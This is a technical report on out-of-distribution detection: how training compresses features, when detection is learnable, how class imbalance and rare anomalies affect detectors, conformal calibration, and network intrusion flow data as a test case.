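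In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary training can discard signs that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose every training image is a microscope slide of colon tissue. The general look of a slide is the same in every class, so it does not help to predict the label. Representing it therefore does almost nothing to improve the training objective, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages features that do not improve classification. The resulting classifier may be very accurate on slides but have few features that distinguish a slide from a photograph of a street.

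This effect shows up in the covariance of the features, which is the sum of two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

The first term describes how the class means differ, and the second describes the variation within classes. With C classes, the means can differ in at most C − 1 directions. If training removes nearly all variation within classes, the features effectively vary only in those directions. Yang and colleagues studied eight specialised image collections, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food. Their ResNet-50 networks had 2,048 features, but in six of the collections the effective number of directions was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes.

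The extreme case is neural collapse, which *MahaVar* describes as a pattern that emerges late in training. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread as far apart in angle as possible. This is ideal for classification, but *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the same compression makes networks miss some very simple unknown inputs.

Yang and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour distances are nearly useless if known and unknown inputs look alike in the class directions and vary little in the others. They prove a similar result for confidence scores. The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions of low variance, but shrinkage limits that weight, and a deviation that training has almost erased may still be too small to detect. In practice, training weakened these deviations but did not eliminate them. In 38 of 40 tests, the features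 of unknown inputs still had more energy outside the class directions than those of known inputs.

Their remedy uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images without class labels. While the new network learns to classify, it must also reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that does not help separate the classes. For images from other domains, this reduced the average FPR95 across the eight collections by 11.6 percentage points with the Mahalanobis detector and 12.9 points with nearest-neighbour distance. For unknown classes from the same domain, the improvement was slight at best.

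Recognising a new type of tissue is harder than recognising that an image is not a tissue slide. With DINOv2's own features, the FPR95 was 81.21% for held-out classes from the same domain but 1.09% for images from other domains.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect unknown inputs from known ones alone. Let R_in be a detector's error rate on known inputs, R_out its error rate on unknown inputs, and α the share of inputs that are unknown. Its total error rate is:

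R(α) = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out

Detection is learnable in their sense if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows. The algorithm must achieve this for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration and for every α. This is possible only if the lowest possible total error equals (1 − α) times the lowest possible R_in plus α times the lowest possible R_out. One rule must therefore be able to do as well as possible on both known and unknown inputs.

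Overlap can break this condition. Suppose a feature has three possible values, a, b and c. Half of the known inputs have the value a and half have b, while half of the unknown inputs have b and half have c. Accepting everything gives no errors on known inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on unknown inputs, but no rule can avoid both kinds of error at b:

| Rule | Total error | If 10% of inputs are unknown | If 90% are unknown |
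|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a and b | α/2 | 5% | 45% |
| Accept only a | (1 − α)/2 | 45% | 5% |

The training data contain only known inputs, so they provide no information about α. Any rule the algorithm chooses will therefore be far from the best for some values of α, however large the training set is.

Detection can still be useful when classes overlap. In the example, scoring a lowest and c highest gives an AUROC of 0.875. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of near-optimal error for every mix. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* notes that detection can be learnable despite overlap if α is known in advance, but developers of a safety monitor will rarely know it.

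AUROC does not depend on α, but overlap can still prevent learning. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves this for cases where different unknown distributions require different rankings. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, with known inputs centred on 0 and unknown ones on 2, ranking inputs by x gave an AUROC of 0.921. If the unknown inputs were centred on −2 instead, ranking by −x would give the same AUROC. A single score used for both cases can average at most 0.855, which is achieved by ranking inputs by their distance from 0. The class-split experiments showed much the same problem when the best score directions for different held-out classes were opposite.

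Removing the overlap does not make detection learnable in general. Any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between known and unknown inputs, and the true boundary could be arbitrarily close to the known inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves that learning can be impossible even when the detector can be arbitrarily complex.

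However, if every unknown input is guaranteed to be more than a distance τ from every possible known input, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training input and reject the rest. It will never accept an unknown input, and its false-alarm rate will fall towards zero as the training inputs fill the known region. The same paper gives detectors for cases where known and unknown inputs do not overlap and one of the two has a sufficiently smooth density.

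But a detector of this kind may need an enormous training set. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 5τ. With d features, each training input covers at most 1/5ᵈ of the ball's volume. With ten features, the detector would need more than nine million training inputs to accept 95% of known inputs. Real data usually lie in a much smaller region, which makes the task easier. However, nobody can verify the gap for classes that have not appeared yet.

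Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style, and that no single algorithm will work in every setting. Their theory therefore supports far OOD detection much more strongly than detection of a new class that resembles a known one.

### Training known classes to lie apart

One response to overlap is metric learning, which trains the network to keep classes apart using distances between inputs. A common version, the triplet loss, compares an input with one from its own class and one from another class. It penalises the network unless the input from the other class is farther away by some margin.

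In *Variational- and metric-based deep latent space for out-of-distribution detection*, Dinari and Freifeld (2022) address the problem that many unknown inputs fall inside the Gaussians of known classes. They train a new feature space in which each known class is close to a round Gaussian. As appliedAI explains, the training objective combines a triplet loss, a term that makes each class more Gaussian and a term that pushes the classes apart. The detector then fits a Gaussian to each class in several layers of the network and uses a VAE to adjust the scores.

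Dinari and Freifeld report state-of-the-art results on common benchmarks without using unknown inputs for training or tuning, which makes their method attractive for monitors that must handle unforeseen inputs. However, the method changes the shape of the classes, combines several layers and adjusts the scores, so the overall result does not show how much separation contributed.

No term in the training objective refers to unknown inputs, so training can affect them only indirectly. Separating the known classes can help by leaving empty space between them. For example, a network could use roof height as well as length to distinguish cars from vans, which would make the 5.25-metre van easy to classify. A tractor as short as a car but as tall as a van would then fit neither class, and the detector could reject it. But a tractor with the length and height of a car would still look like a car.

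Pulling each class into a tighter cluster may even hurt detection. In the experiment described earlier, Ray found that detection was slightly worse with such a penalty, and suggests that the penalty distorts the covariance and leaves less room between classes. Variation between runs is one reason for caution. Another is that Ray's final score came from a small network trained partly on house-number images, which were also one of the three kinds of unknown image in the test.

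*FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) compares near and far OOD images in more detail. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a normalising flow on its features. The training objective combines a term that raises the likelihood of known inputs with a contrastive loss. This loss makes inputs of the same class likely under each other's Gaussians and inputs of different classes unlikely. An input gets a low anomaly score if it has a high density under any class.

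The table gives AUROCs for two types of network. The far OOD figures are averages over six image collections, and the near OOD images come from the other CIFAR set.

| Known data and network | Unknown images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis | FlowCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | far | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | near | 0.865 | 0.639 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | far | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.964 |
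| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | near | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | 0.765 | 0.425 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | far | 0.653 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | near | 0.729 | 0.430 | 0.670 |

FlowCon beat both of these scores on far OOD images in all four cases. On near OOD images, it was clearly better than both with ResNet-18 but worse than the highest class probability with WideResNet. Even its better near OOD result on CIFAR-100 had an FPR95 of 67.6%. The Mahalanobis detector's near OOD results on CIFAR-100 were below chance, so a detector that uses a classifier's own features can also rank OOD images as more typical than in-distribution ones.

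FlowCon cannot remove overlap that exists in those features. If a cat image and a dog image have identical features, the flow gives them identical outputs. Because a flow is invertible, it neither adds nor removes information that could distinguish known inputs from unknown ones. FlowCon's gains with ResNet-18 therefore show that the features already contained information that the simpler scores did not use. Aathreya and Canavan attribute the weaker WideResNet results partly to that network having only 128 features, compared with 512 for ResNet-18. In their plots, near-OOD images still overlap with known classes of similar meaning, even after training has separated the known classes into distinct clusters.

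## What happens when classes are unbalanced

Two kinds of imbalance affect density-based rejection. Some known classes may have far fewer training samples than others, which makes the detector itself less reliable. Anomalies may also be far rarer than normal inputs during use, which does not change the detector but can make almost all of its alarms false.

### A rare class under a density threshold

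Suppose a detector uses one feature. Known inputs come from two Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1, a common class centred at 0 and a rare class centred at 6. The common class supplies 99% of known inputs, so their density is:

p(x) = 0.99 φ(x) + 0.01 φ(x − 6)

Here φ is the standard normal density. The detector uses the exact p(x) and rejects inputs with a density below 0.0044, which include the 0.27% of the common class more than 3 units from 0. The density at the centre of the rare class is only about 0.0040, so the detector rejects even the most typical member of that class, and about 99.9% of the class.

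The overall false-alarm rate is still only about 1.3%, which would look excellent in a summary, but nearly four in five of those false alarms come from the rare class. The failure also starts abruptly. The table shows the effect on the rare class at different mixes when the threshold always rejects 0.27% of the common class.

| Rare class's share of known inputs | Share of the rare class rejected |
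|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 1% | 99.9% |

Between 2% and 1%, the peak of the rare class sinks below the threshold.

The smallest-distance score avoids this error because it drops the class priors. If the detector rejects inputs more than 3 units from both means, it rejects only about 0.1% of each class. However, it now accepts everything from 3 to 9, so it will miss any unknown inputs in that range. This is a serious drawback for the sake of protecting 1% of known inputs, but it may be justified if the rare class is a serious disease or a dangerous kind of attack.

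### Too few samples of the rare class

A rare class's mean is hard to estimate from few samples, and dropping the priors doesn't change this. With n samples from the class and d features, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the estimated and true means averages d/n. This error increases the average squared distance from new inputs of the class to the estimated mean by about d/n, even if the covariance matrix is exactly right.

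The usual test sets for this problem are long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which class sizes fall steadily from the most common class to the rarest. The imbalance ratio, the largest class size divided by the smallest, is usually 100, so classes shrink from 5,000 images to 50 in CIFAR10-LT and from 500 to 5 in CIFAR100-LT. With 512 Gaussian features and a known covariance matrix, a threshold that accepts 95% of the most common class would reject about 9% of the rarest class in CIFAR10-LT and about 90% in CIFAR100-LT. The error would be smaller for real features that effectively vary in fewer directions.

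A class's spread is even harder to estimate from five samples. Sharing one covariance matrix avoids that problem, but the shared matrix weights each class by its size, so it mainly describes the common classes. Suppose the rare class in the 99-to-1 example had a standard deviation of 2 and lay far from the common class. The shared variance would be 1.03, and a threshold of three shared standard deviations would reject 0.2% of the common class but 13% of the rare one. If the rare class were unusually compact instead, the same threshold would accept unknown inputs around it.

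According to *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026), the features of rare classes in trained networks are also sparse, unevenly spread and biased towards those of the common classes, which makes distances to those rare classes unstable.

### Minority collapse

Imbalance can also stop a network from learning to separate its rare classes, a failure called minority collapse. When classes are balanced, long training tends towards neural collapse, which spreads the class means far apart. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted minority collapse for unbalanced classes in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* and then observed it in experiments.

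A network's last layer has one weight vector wₖ for each class k, and the class's score is wₖ·h, where h is the feature vector. To make the problem tractable, Fang and colleagues treat the weights and features as free variables and limit their average squared lengths as a stand-in for weight decay. The training loss is an average over examples, so the common classes dominate it. The loss is therefore lowest when the common classes' weight vectors are spread apart and the rare classes' weight vectors are closer together.

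"Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model: Minority Collapse in Imbalanced Training" proves that the differences between the rare classes' weight vectors shrink to zero as the imbalance ratio goes to infinity. In its numerical solutions, the vectors merge at a finite ratio. Once two classes share a weight vector, their scores are equal for every input, so features that distinguish them no longer reduce the training loss. Several rare classes may then occupy the same region of feature space, leaving a density-based detector little information to separate them from a new class.

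Ordinary networks behaved the same way, though complete collapse sometimes required extreme imbalance. In a ResNet-18 trained on seven common and three rare classes, the rare classes' vectors merged at a common-to-rare ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, which left only one or two training images per rare class. However, the angles between these vectors shrink well before the vectors merge, and stronger weight decay causes collapse at lower ratios.

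Adding training examples of common classes can reduce accuracy on rare classes, even when the number of rare examples stays the same. Fang and colleagues kept six training images per rare class in Fashion-MNIST and found that accuracy on those classes was lower when each common class had 1,000 times as many images than when all classes were the same size. In the unbalanced case with seven common classes, a ResNet-18 classified only 5.5% of rare test images correctly, below the 10% expected from random guessing, because it assigned many of them to common classes. Repeating the rare images during training raised this to only 8.1%.

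### Long-tailed image benchmarks

*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was the starting point for work on how imbalance affects OOD detection. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and its unbalanced version, CIFAR10-LT, and tested six detectors on six collections of unknown images. AUROC was lower for every detector when the training data was unbalanced, by 4 to 14 percentage points. It fell from 0.859 to 0.723 for the highest class probability and from 0.967 to 0.899 for outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on auxiliary outlier images.

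Wang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of known inputs rejected when the threshold detects 95% of unknown inputs. This reverses the definition used so far in this report, so "false alarms at 95% detection" is a clearer name. For outlier exposure, this rate rose from 14.6% to 34.8%.

Part of the decline may come from having less training data rather than from imbalance, since CIFAR10-LT contains only about 12,400 training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10. A balanced training set of 12,400 images would have separated the two effects. The test sets were balanced, so rejecting images from a rare class affects these results more than it would if that class were as rare in use as in training.

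Standard remedies for unbalanced classification did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three such remedies, including giving rare classes more weight in the loss, and each one slightly lowered AUROC on CIFAR10-LT.

### Why a uniform target fails

For K known classes, outlier exposure minimises:

L = E_known[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_outlier[−(1/K) ∑ₖ log fₖ(x)]

Here fₖ(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to class k, y is the true class and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the classifier assigns every class probability 1/K.

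With two classes in a 99-to-1 mix, an input that carries no information about its class should get probabilities of 99% and 1%, because those are the class frequencies. Outlier exposure instead trains the network to give outliers 50% for each class. For an outlier with the 99-to-1 output, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rare class's score is proportional to 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49, so training pushes that score up strongly. Few real examples of the rare class counteract this, and the network can learn to associate unfamiliar inputs with that class. A rare-class input that the network is unsure about may also get probabilities near 50–50, which is the target for outliers.

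Wang and colleagues' feature plots fit this explanation. After outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, rare classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with unknown images, while common classes such as airplanes and birds stayed well separated from them. On balanced CIFAR-10, all the classes stayed well separated from unknown images.

PASCL still trains the classifier to predict a uniform distribution over the classes for outliers, but adds a contrastive loss for the rare classes. This loss pulls images of the same rare class together and pushes them away from outliers and from other rare classes. It does not pull the outliers together, because they have little in common. A second stage retrains a separate output layer, used only for classification, with a correction for class size.

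PASCL improved classification much more than out-of-distribution detection. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy on rare classes from 20.9% to 36.3%, but raised AUROC only from 0.663 to 0.680. The false alarm rate at 95% detection was still 87.5%.

A more direct remedy replaces the uniform target with an extra class for outliers. The classifier then has K + 1 outputs, and the probability of the extra class is the anomaly score. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, call the uniform distribution an ineffective prior and use an outlier class instead. On CIFAR100-LT, this change alone raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.739.

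The full method, RSCL, reached an AUROC of 0.761. It adds contrastive losses that separate outliers from both rare and common classes, and whose strength depends on class size and grows during training. It also selects outliers by how closely they resemble rare or common classes. Compared with outlier exposure, RSCL reduced false alarms at 95% detection from 68.5% to 62.9% and raised accuracy on rare classes from 19.3% to 22.9%. The gains were larger on CIFAR10-LT, where AUROC rose from 0.886 to 0.935 and rare-class accuracy rose from 60.9% to 70.4%.

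NTOM and SOFL, two detectors in the 2022 comparison, used one or more outlier classes before these methods did. Their AUROCs on CIFAR10-LT were 0.929 and 0.911, compared with 0.910 for PASCL, but they were considerably worse at classifying known images. When Feng and colleagues reran all three methods, the AUROCs were almost identical, at about 0.906.

All these methods need a large collection of outlier images. *VMF-GOS* (2026) criticises this dependence and creates virtual outliers instead.

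### Correcting the bias towards common classes

Imbalance causes other errors besides the rejection of rare classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined the mistakes of three detectors on CIFAR10-LT. The known inputs that the detectors wrongly rejected came mostly from rare classes, and the unknown inputs that they wrongly accepted were mostly labelled as common classes.

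Bayes' rule gives the size of the bias. Let P(k|x) be the probability of class k if x is a known input, and let πₖ be that class's share of the known inputs. To find the odds that x is known if all the classes were equally common, multiply the original odds by:

B(x) = (1/K) ∑ₖ P(k|x)/πₖ

In the 99-to-1 example, B(x) is 50 for an input that clearly belongs to the rare class and about 0.5 for one clearly in the common class. If the detector gives a rare-class input a 10% chance of being known, the correction raises that chance to about 85%.

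Liu and colleagues use a similar factor but apply it to the probability instead of the odds. In the example, this would turn 10% into 500%, which is impossible. They therefore learn an additional factor for each class and input, and penalise results above 100%. On CIFAR10-LT, their uncorrected detector had an AUROC of 0.901. A constant additional factor gave 0.898, while the learned one gave 0.922. Correcting a trained detector, without retraining it, gave at most 0.909.

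The correction also helped other detectors. It raised AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 0.883 to 0.893 for a version of the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet-LT, adding the correction to PASCL raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.747 and reduced the reported FPR95 from 87.5% to 74.4%.

The correction relies on the classifier's predicted labels, so if the classifier assigns an unknown input to a rare class, B(x) makes the detector more likely to accept it. The method still helps overall because classifiers assign unknown inputs to common classes more often than to rare ones.

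### Pretraining and recent results

A network pretrained on a large, varied collection of images depends less on the few examples in a rare class. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a network and adjusts its internal averages and variances to the new data. It then links each image to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and a second network combines the features of linked images.

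The table gives AUROC, reported FPR95 and accuracy on the less common half of the classes, in that order. COCL is a 2024 method that uses an outlier class. Udayangani and colleagues define FPR95 in the usual way but reprint figures from Wang and colleagues, who use the reverse definition. It is therefore unclear which definition Udayangani and colleagues used for their new results.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
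|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.898 / 34.7% / 62.8% | 0.729 / 68.9% / 18.0% | 0.663 / 88.2% / 20.9% |
| PASCL | 0.910 / 33.4% / 68.0% | 0.733 / 67.4% / 26.7% | 0.680 / 87.5% / 36.3% |
| COCL | 0.933 / 30.9% / 77.9% | 0.783 / 74.1% / 29.4% | 0.699 / 87.5% / 28.1% |
| Pretrained, Mahalanobis | 0.929 / 28.8% / 78.1% | 0.749 / 67.3% / 38.2% | 0.689 / 85.9% / 29.6% |
| Pretrained, highest class probability | 0.941 / 23.2% / 78.1% | 0.790 / 58.9% / 38.2% | 0.723 / 85.1% / 29.6% |
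| Pretrained, with graph | 0.974 / 10.6% / 88.8% | 0.851 / 50.3% / 51.2% | 0.748 / 82.4% / 38.3% |

With a pretrained network, even the highest class probability had a better AUROC than COCL on all three datasets, which is good evidence that poor features cause much of the difficulty. The Mahalanobis distance was worse than the highest class probability each time, as expected if the means of rare classes are poorly estimated and the covariance matrix mainly fits the common classes.

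The graph results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the network used in the CIFAR tests was trained on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, and one of the six unknown datasets, Tiny ImageNet, also comes from ImageNet. Second, the method builds its graph from a batch of known and unknown test images, so an image's score depends on the rest of the batch. A monitor that receives one input at a time, and very few unknown ones, may not get the same benefit.

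A method's results can differ between studies by more than the claimed improvements. On ImageNet-LT, EnergyOE, a variant of outlier exposure, had an AUROC of 0.648 in Wang and colleagues' tests but 0.756 in Feng and colleagues' tests, where PASCL had 0.686. COCL's result on the same dataset ranges from 0.699 to 0.739 across three studies.

Medical images are a more realistic test because some diseases really are rare. *MARVEL* trains three classifiers on shared features, each adjusting for class size by a different amount, and a fourth output that only separates known images from outliers. If the true class is y, training adds τ log(πₖ/π_y) to the score of each competing class k, where τ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the classifier. If the competitor is 50 times as common as the true class, this adds 3.9τ to the competitor's score, so the network has to separate the rare class by a wider margin.

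Anudeep and Sundaresan tested the method on medical images with an imbalance ratio of 50. They report that, compared with earlier methods, it reduced FPR95 by an average of 8.45% on retinal photographs, 13.02% on skin lesions and 36.90% on colon tissue.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that treats every known class fairly may be of little use if anomalies are rare. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. Let π be the base rate, the share of inputs that are anomalies, let D be the share of anomalies detected and let F be the false-alarm rate. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is:

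precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

For a detector with D = 95% and F = 5%:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a million inputs contain 1,000 anomalies. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 950 of them but also raises 49,950 false alarms, so its precision is about 1.9%. Catching the other 50 would raise precision only to about 2%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

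Axelsson considered a system that records a million events a day, about 20 of which belong to attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack, it could flag only one in 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct.

AUROC hides this problem because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. Suppose normal inputs have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies have a mean of 3.29 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is 0.99, and one possible threshold gives the 95% detection and 5% false alarms used above. Higher thresholds give very different results at a base rate of one in a thousand:

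| False-alarm rate | Anomalies detected | Precision | Alarms per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.9% | 50,900 |
| 1% | 83% | 7.7% | 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 37% | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 77% | 430 |

AUROC covers all false-positive rates, but only a tiny part of that range is useful when anomalies are rare. If one normal input in a thousand scored higher than every anomaly, the AUROC would fall only from 0.990 to 0.989, but the precision of a detector that caught a third of the anomalies would fall from 77% to about 25%.

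Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and a test measures it realistically only if the test set has a realistic mix of known and unknown images. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-LT test, half the images were unknown. PASCL detected 95% of them but also flagged 87.5% of the known images, which gives a precision of 52%. If only one image in a thousand were unknown, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of 0.11%, barely better than the 0.1% expected from raising alarms at random.

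Unbalanced known classes make the problem worse by adding false alarms. In the example with classes at 0 and 6, suppose one input in a thousand is unknown and every unknown input lies far from both classes. The density threshold rejects all the unknown inputs, but it also rejects so much of the rare class that only about 7% of its alarms are for unknown inputs. Dropping the class priors raises that share to about 43%.

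### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on the consequences of each error. If a missed anomaly costs c_miss and a false alarm costs c_false, rejecting an input with score s minimises the expected cost when:

p(s|anomaly) / p(s|normal) > c_false(1 − π) / (c_miss π)

For the Gaussian scores above and a base rate of one in a thousand, a 5% false-alarm rate is best if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best rate is about 1%, and if it is ten times as bad, about 0.1%. Low precision can therefore be acceptable when false alarms have minor consequences, but it is much harder to justify if each alarm makes a car brake sharply or takes an analyst's time.

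The rule is optimal only if the densities, the base rate and the weights given to each type of error are correct. The density of unknown inputs is usually the hardest to obtain. Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate from normal data, but their estimate of the missed-anomaly rate depends on which example anomalies they choose.

### Thresholds for each class

A detector with a single threshold can keep false alarms below 5% overall and still reject every member of a rare class that makes up 1% of inputs. To prevent this, developers can set a separate threshold for each class, using known inputs held out from training. The detector then accepts an input if it passes any class's threshold. If each threshold accepts 95% of its own class, no known class has a false-alarm rate above 5%.

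If the detector instead checks only the threshold of the predicted class, it will compare any rare-class input mistaken for a common class with the wrong threshold. If the classifier often makes this mistake, the detector might reject far more than 5% of rare-class inputs. Accepting an input that passes any class's threshold avoids this, but each extra class gives unknown inputs another chance to be accepted.

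### Conformal calibration

A threshold estimated from a few held-out inputs may be inaccurate. Conformal calibration allows for this. It compares the anomaly score of a new input x with those of n held-out known inputs and computes a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects x if p(x) is at most α. If x comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs, the probability of rejecting it is at most α. This holds for any score, even one from a density model that fits badly, as long as the held-out inputs were not used to fit it.

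The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 5%, a particular detector's actual false-alarm rate will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With n held-out inputs, the p-value is always at least 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 inputs and a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

A rare class with only ten held-out inputs cannot produce a p-value below 1/11, or about 9%. If the significance level α is 5% and the detector accepts anything that passes for at least one class, it will accept every input. Each class needs at least 19 held-out inputs before the detector can reject anything at that level, and the rarest class in CIFAR100-LT has only five training images. Developers can calibrate several rare classes together, but the guarantee then applies only to their average, not to each class.

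The guarantee also fails if the proportions of the known classes change. The density detector in the 99-to-1 example has an overall false-alarm rate of 1.3%. If the rare class grows to 10% of known inputs and the detector stays the same, the rate rises to about 10%. Separate guarantees for each class still hold when the proportions change, but not when the members of a class start to look different.

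Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate but does not guarantee precision or how many anomalies the detector catches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms in a batch of m inputs to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and raises an alarm for the k inputs with the lowest p-values. This limit holds when the inputs are independent and all the p-values are computed from the same held-out set.

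The procedure needs many held-out inputs when anomalies are rare. In a batch of 10,000 inputs with ten anomalies, raising exactly ten alarms with q = 10% requires p-values of 0.0001 or less, and therefore at least 9,999 held-out inputs. If the anomalies do not stand out enough, the procedure may raise no alarms, which still satisfies the guarantee.

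## Network-flow tables as a test case

Intrusion detection systems monitor a network for attacks. Their data are a hard test for density-based rejection because the columns measure very different things, some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, and the largest class can have 200,000 times as many rows as the smallest.

The usual input is a flow record, a row that summarises one connection. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) defines a flow as the packets that two computers exchange over a certain period using the same addresses, ports and protocol. The record holds totals and averages for those packets but none of their content. Leaving out the content saves space and works with encrypted traffic, but an attack hidden in the text of a web request is visible only through its effect on sizes and timing.

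CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the flow records in the CICIDS2017 dataset, computes more than 80 columns. Part of the row for a short visit to a website might look like this:

| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Destination port | 443 |
| Duration | 1.6 s |
| Outgoing packets | 12 |
| Incoming packets | 20 |
| Packets per second | 20 |
| Outgoing packets per second | 7.5 |
| Incoming packets per second | 12.5 |
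| Largest outgoing packet | 517 bytes |
| Packets with the SYN flag (opens a connection) | 2 |
| Packets with the RST flag (aborts a connection) | 0 |

### Why a Gaussian per class fits badly

Durations and packet counts cannot be negative, and a few are very large. In figures from *SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025), the standard deviation of flow duration is 2.3 times the mean in CICIDS2017 and 21 times the mean in UNSW-NB15, another dataset of simulated attacks. Gaussians with these means and standard deviations would give negative durations to a third of the flows in CICIDS2017 and nearly half of those in UNSW-NB15.

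Heavy tails also cause detectors to accept attacks and reject benign flows. Suppose 99% of benign flows last 1 second and 1% last 100 seconds, so the mean is about 2 seconds and the standard deviation about 10. A 15-second attack is unlike any benign flow, but it is only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, so a detector would accept it. The benign 100-second flows are 10 standard deviations away, so the detector would reject them. Taking logarithms puts the attack at 5.8 standard deviations, but the long benign flows stay at 10 because the logged durations still form two separate clumps, not a bell curve.

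Discrete columns behave the same way. If a flag appears in 1% of benign flows, each flow with the flag is about 10 standard deviations from the mean in that column, which adds 99 to its squared distance if the columns are uncorrelated. For 20 Gaussian features, the threshold that accepts 95% of inputs is 31.4, so one rare but harmless flag is enough to get a flow rejected.

Some columns can also be calculated from others. In the example row, packets per second is the sum of the outgoing and incoming rates. This is true of every flow, so the data have zero variance in one direction and the covariance matrix has no inverse, however many rows the class has. Taking logarithms of every column removes this linear dependence but creates another, since the logarithm of the outgoing rate is the logarithm of outgoing packets minus the logarithm of duration.

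Researchers usually remove some columns first. In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) dropped nearly constant columns, kept one column from each highly correlated group and used a random forest to reduce the rest to 20. Those 20 still include all three packet rates, although one is the sum of the other two, because comparing columns in pairs can miss such sums. In *Latent Sculpting for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Thapa Chhetri, Kumar and colleagues (2025) dropped columns with zero variance and used 71, but they also added outgoing packets divided by duration, which CICFlowMeter already computes.

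### Class sizes and labelling faults in CICIDS2017

CICIDS2017 contains a week of simulated traffic with 14 types of attack. The flow counts below come from *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (Xu and Liu, 2025), except for the benign count, which is misprinted there. The benign count below is the paper's stated total minus the attacks. The packet counts are from Matejek and colleagues, who kept only data-carrying packets that they could assign to a single class.

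| Class | Flows | Packets with data |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,273,097 | 29,185,156 |
| DoS Hulk | 231,073 | 747,340 |
| Port scan | 158,930 | 417 |
| DDoS | 128,027 | 220,160 |
| DoS GoldenEye | 10,293 | 26,198 |
| FTP password guessing | 7,938 | 35,922 |
| SSH password guessing | 5,897 | 90,245 |
| DoS slowloris | 5,796 | 23,593 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,906 |
| Bot | 1,966 | 2,584 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 14,400 |
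| Web cross-site scripting | 652 | 3,198 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 29,865 |
| Web SQL injection | 21 | 19 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 20,181 |

Which attack classes are rare depends on whether you count flows or packets. Port scans are the second most common attack by flows but almost disappear if you count only packets that carry data. Heartbleed has 11 flows but more than 20,000 packets.

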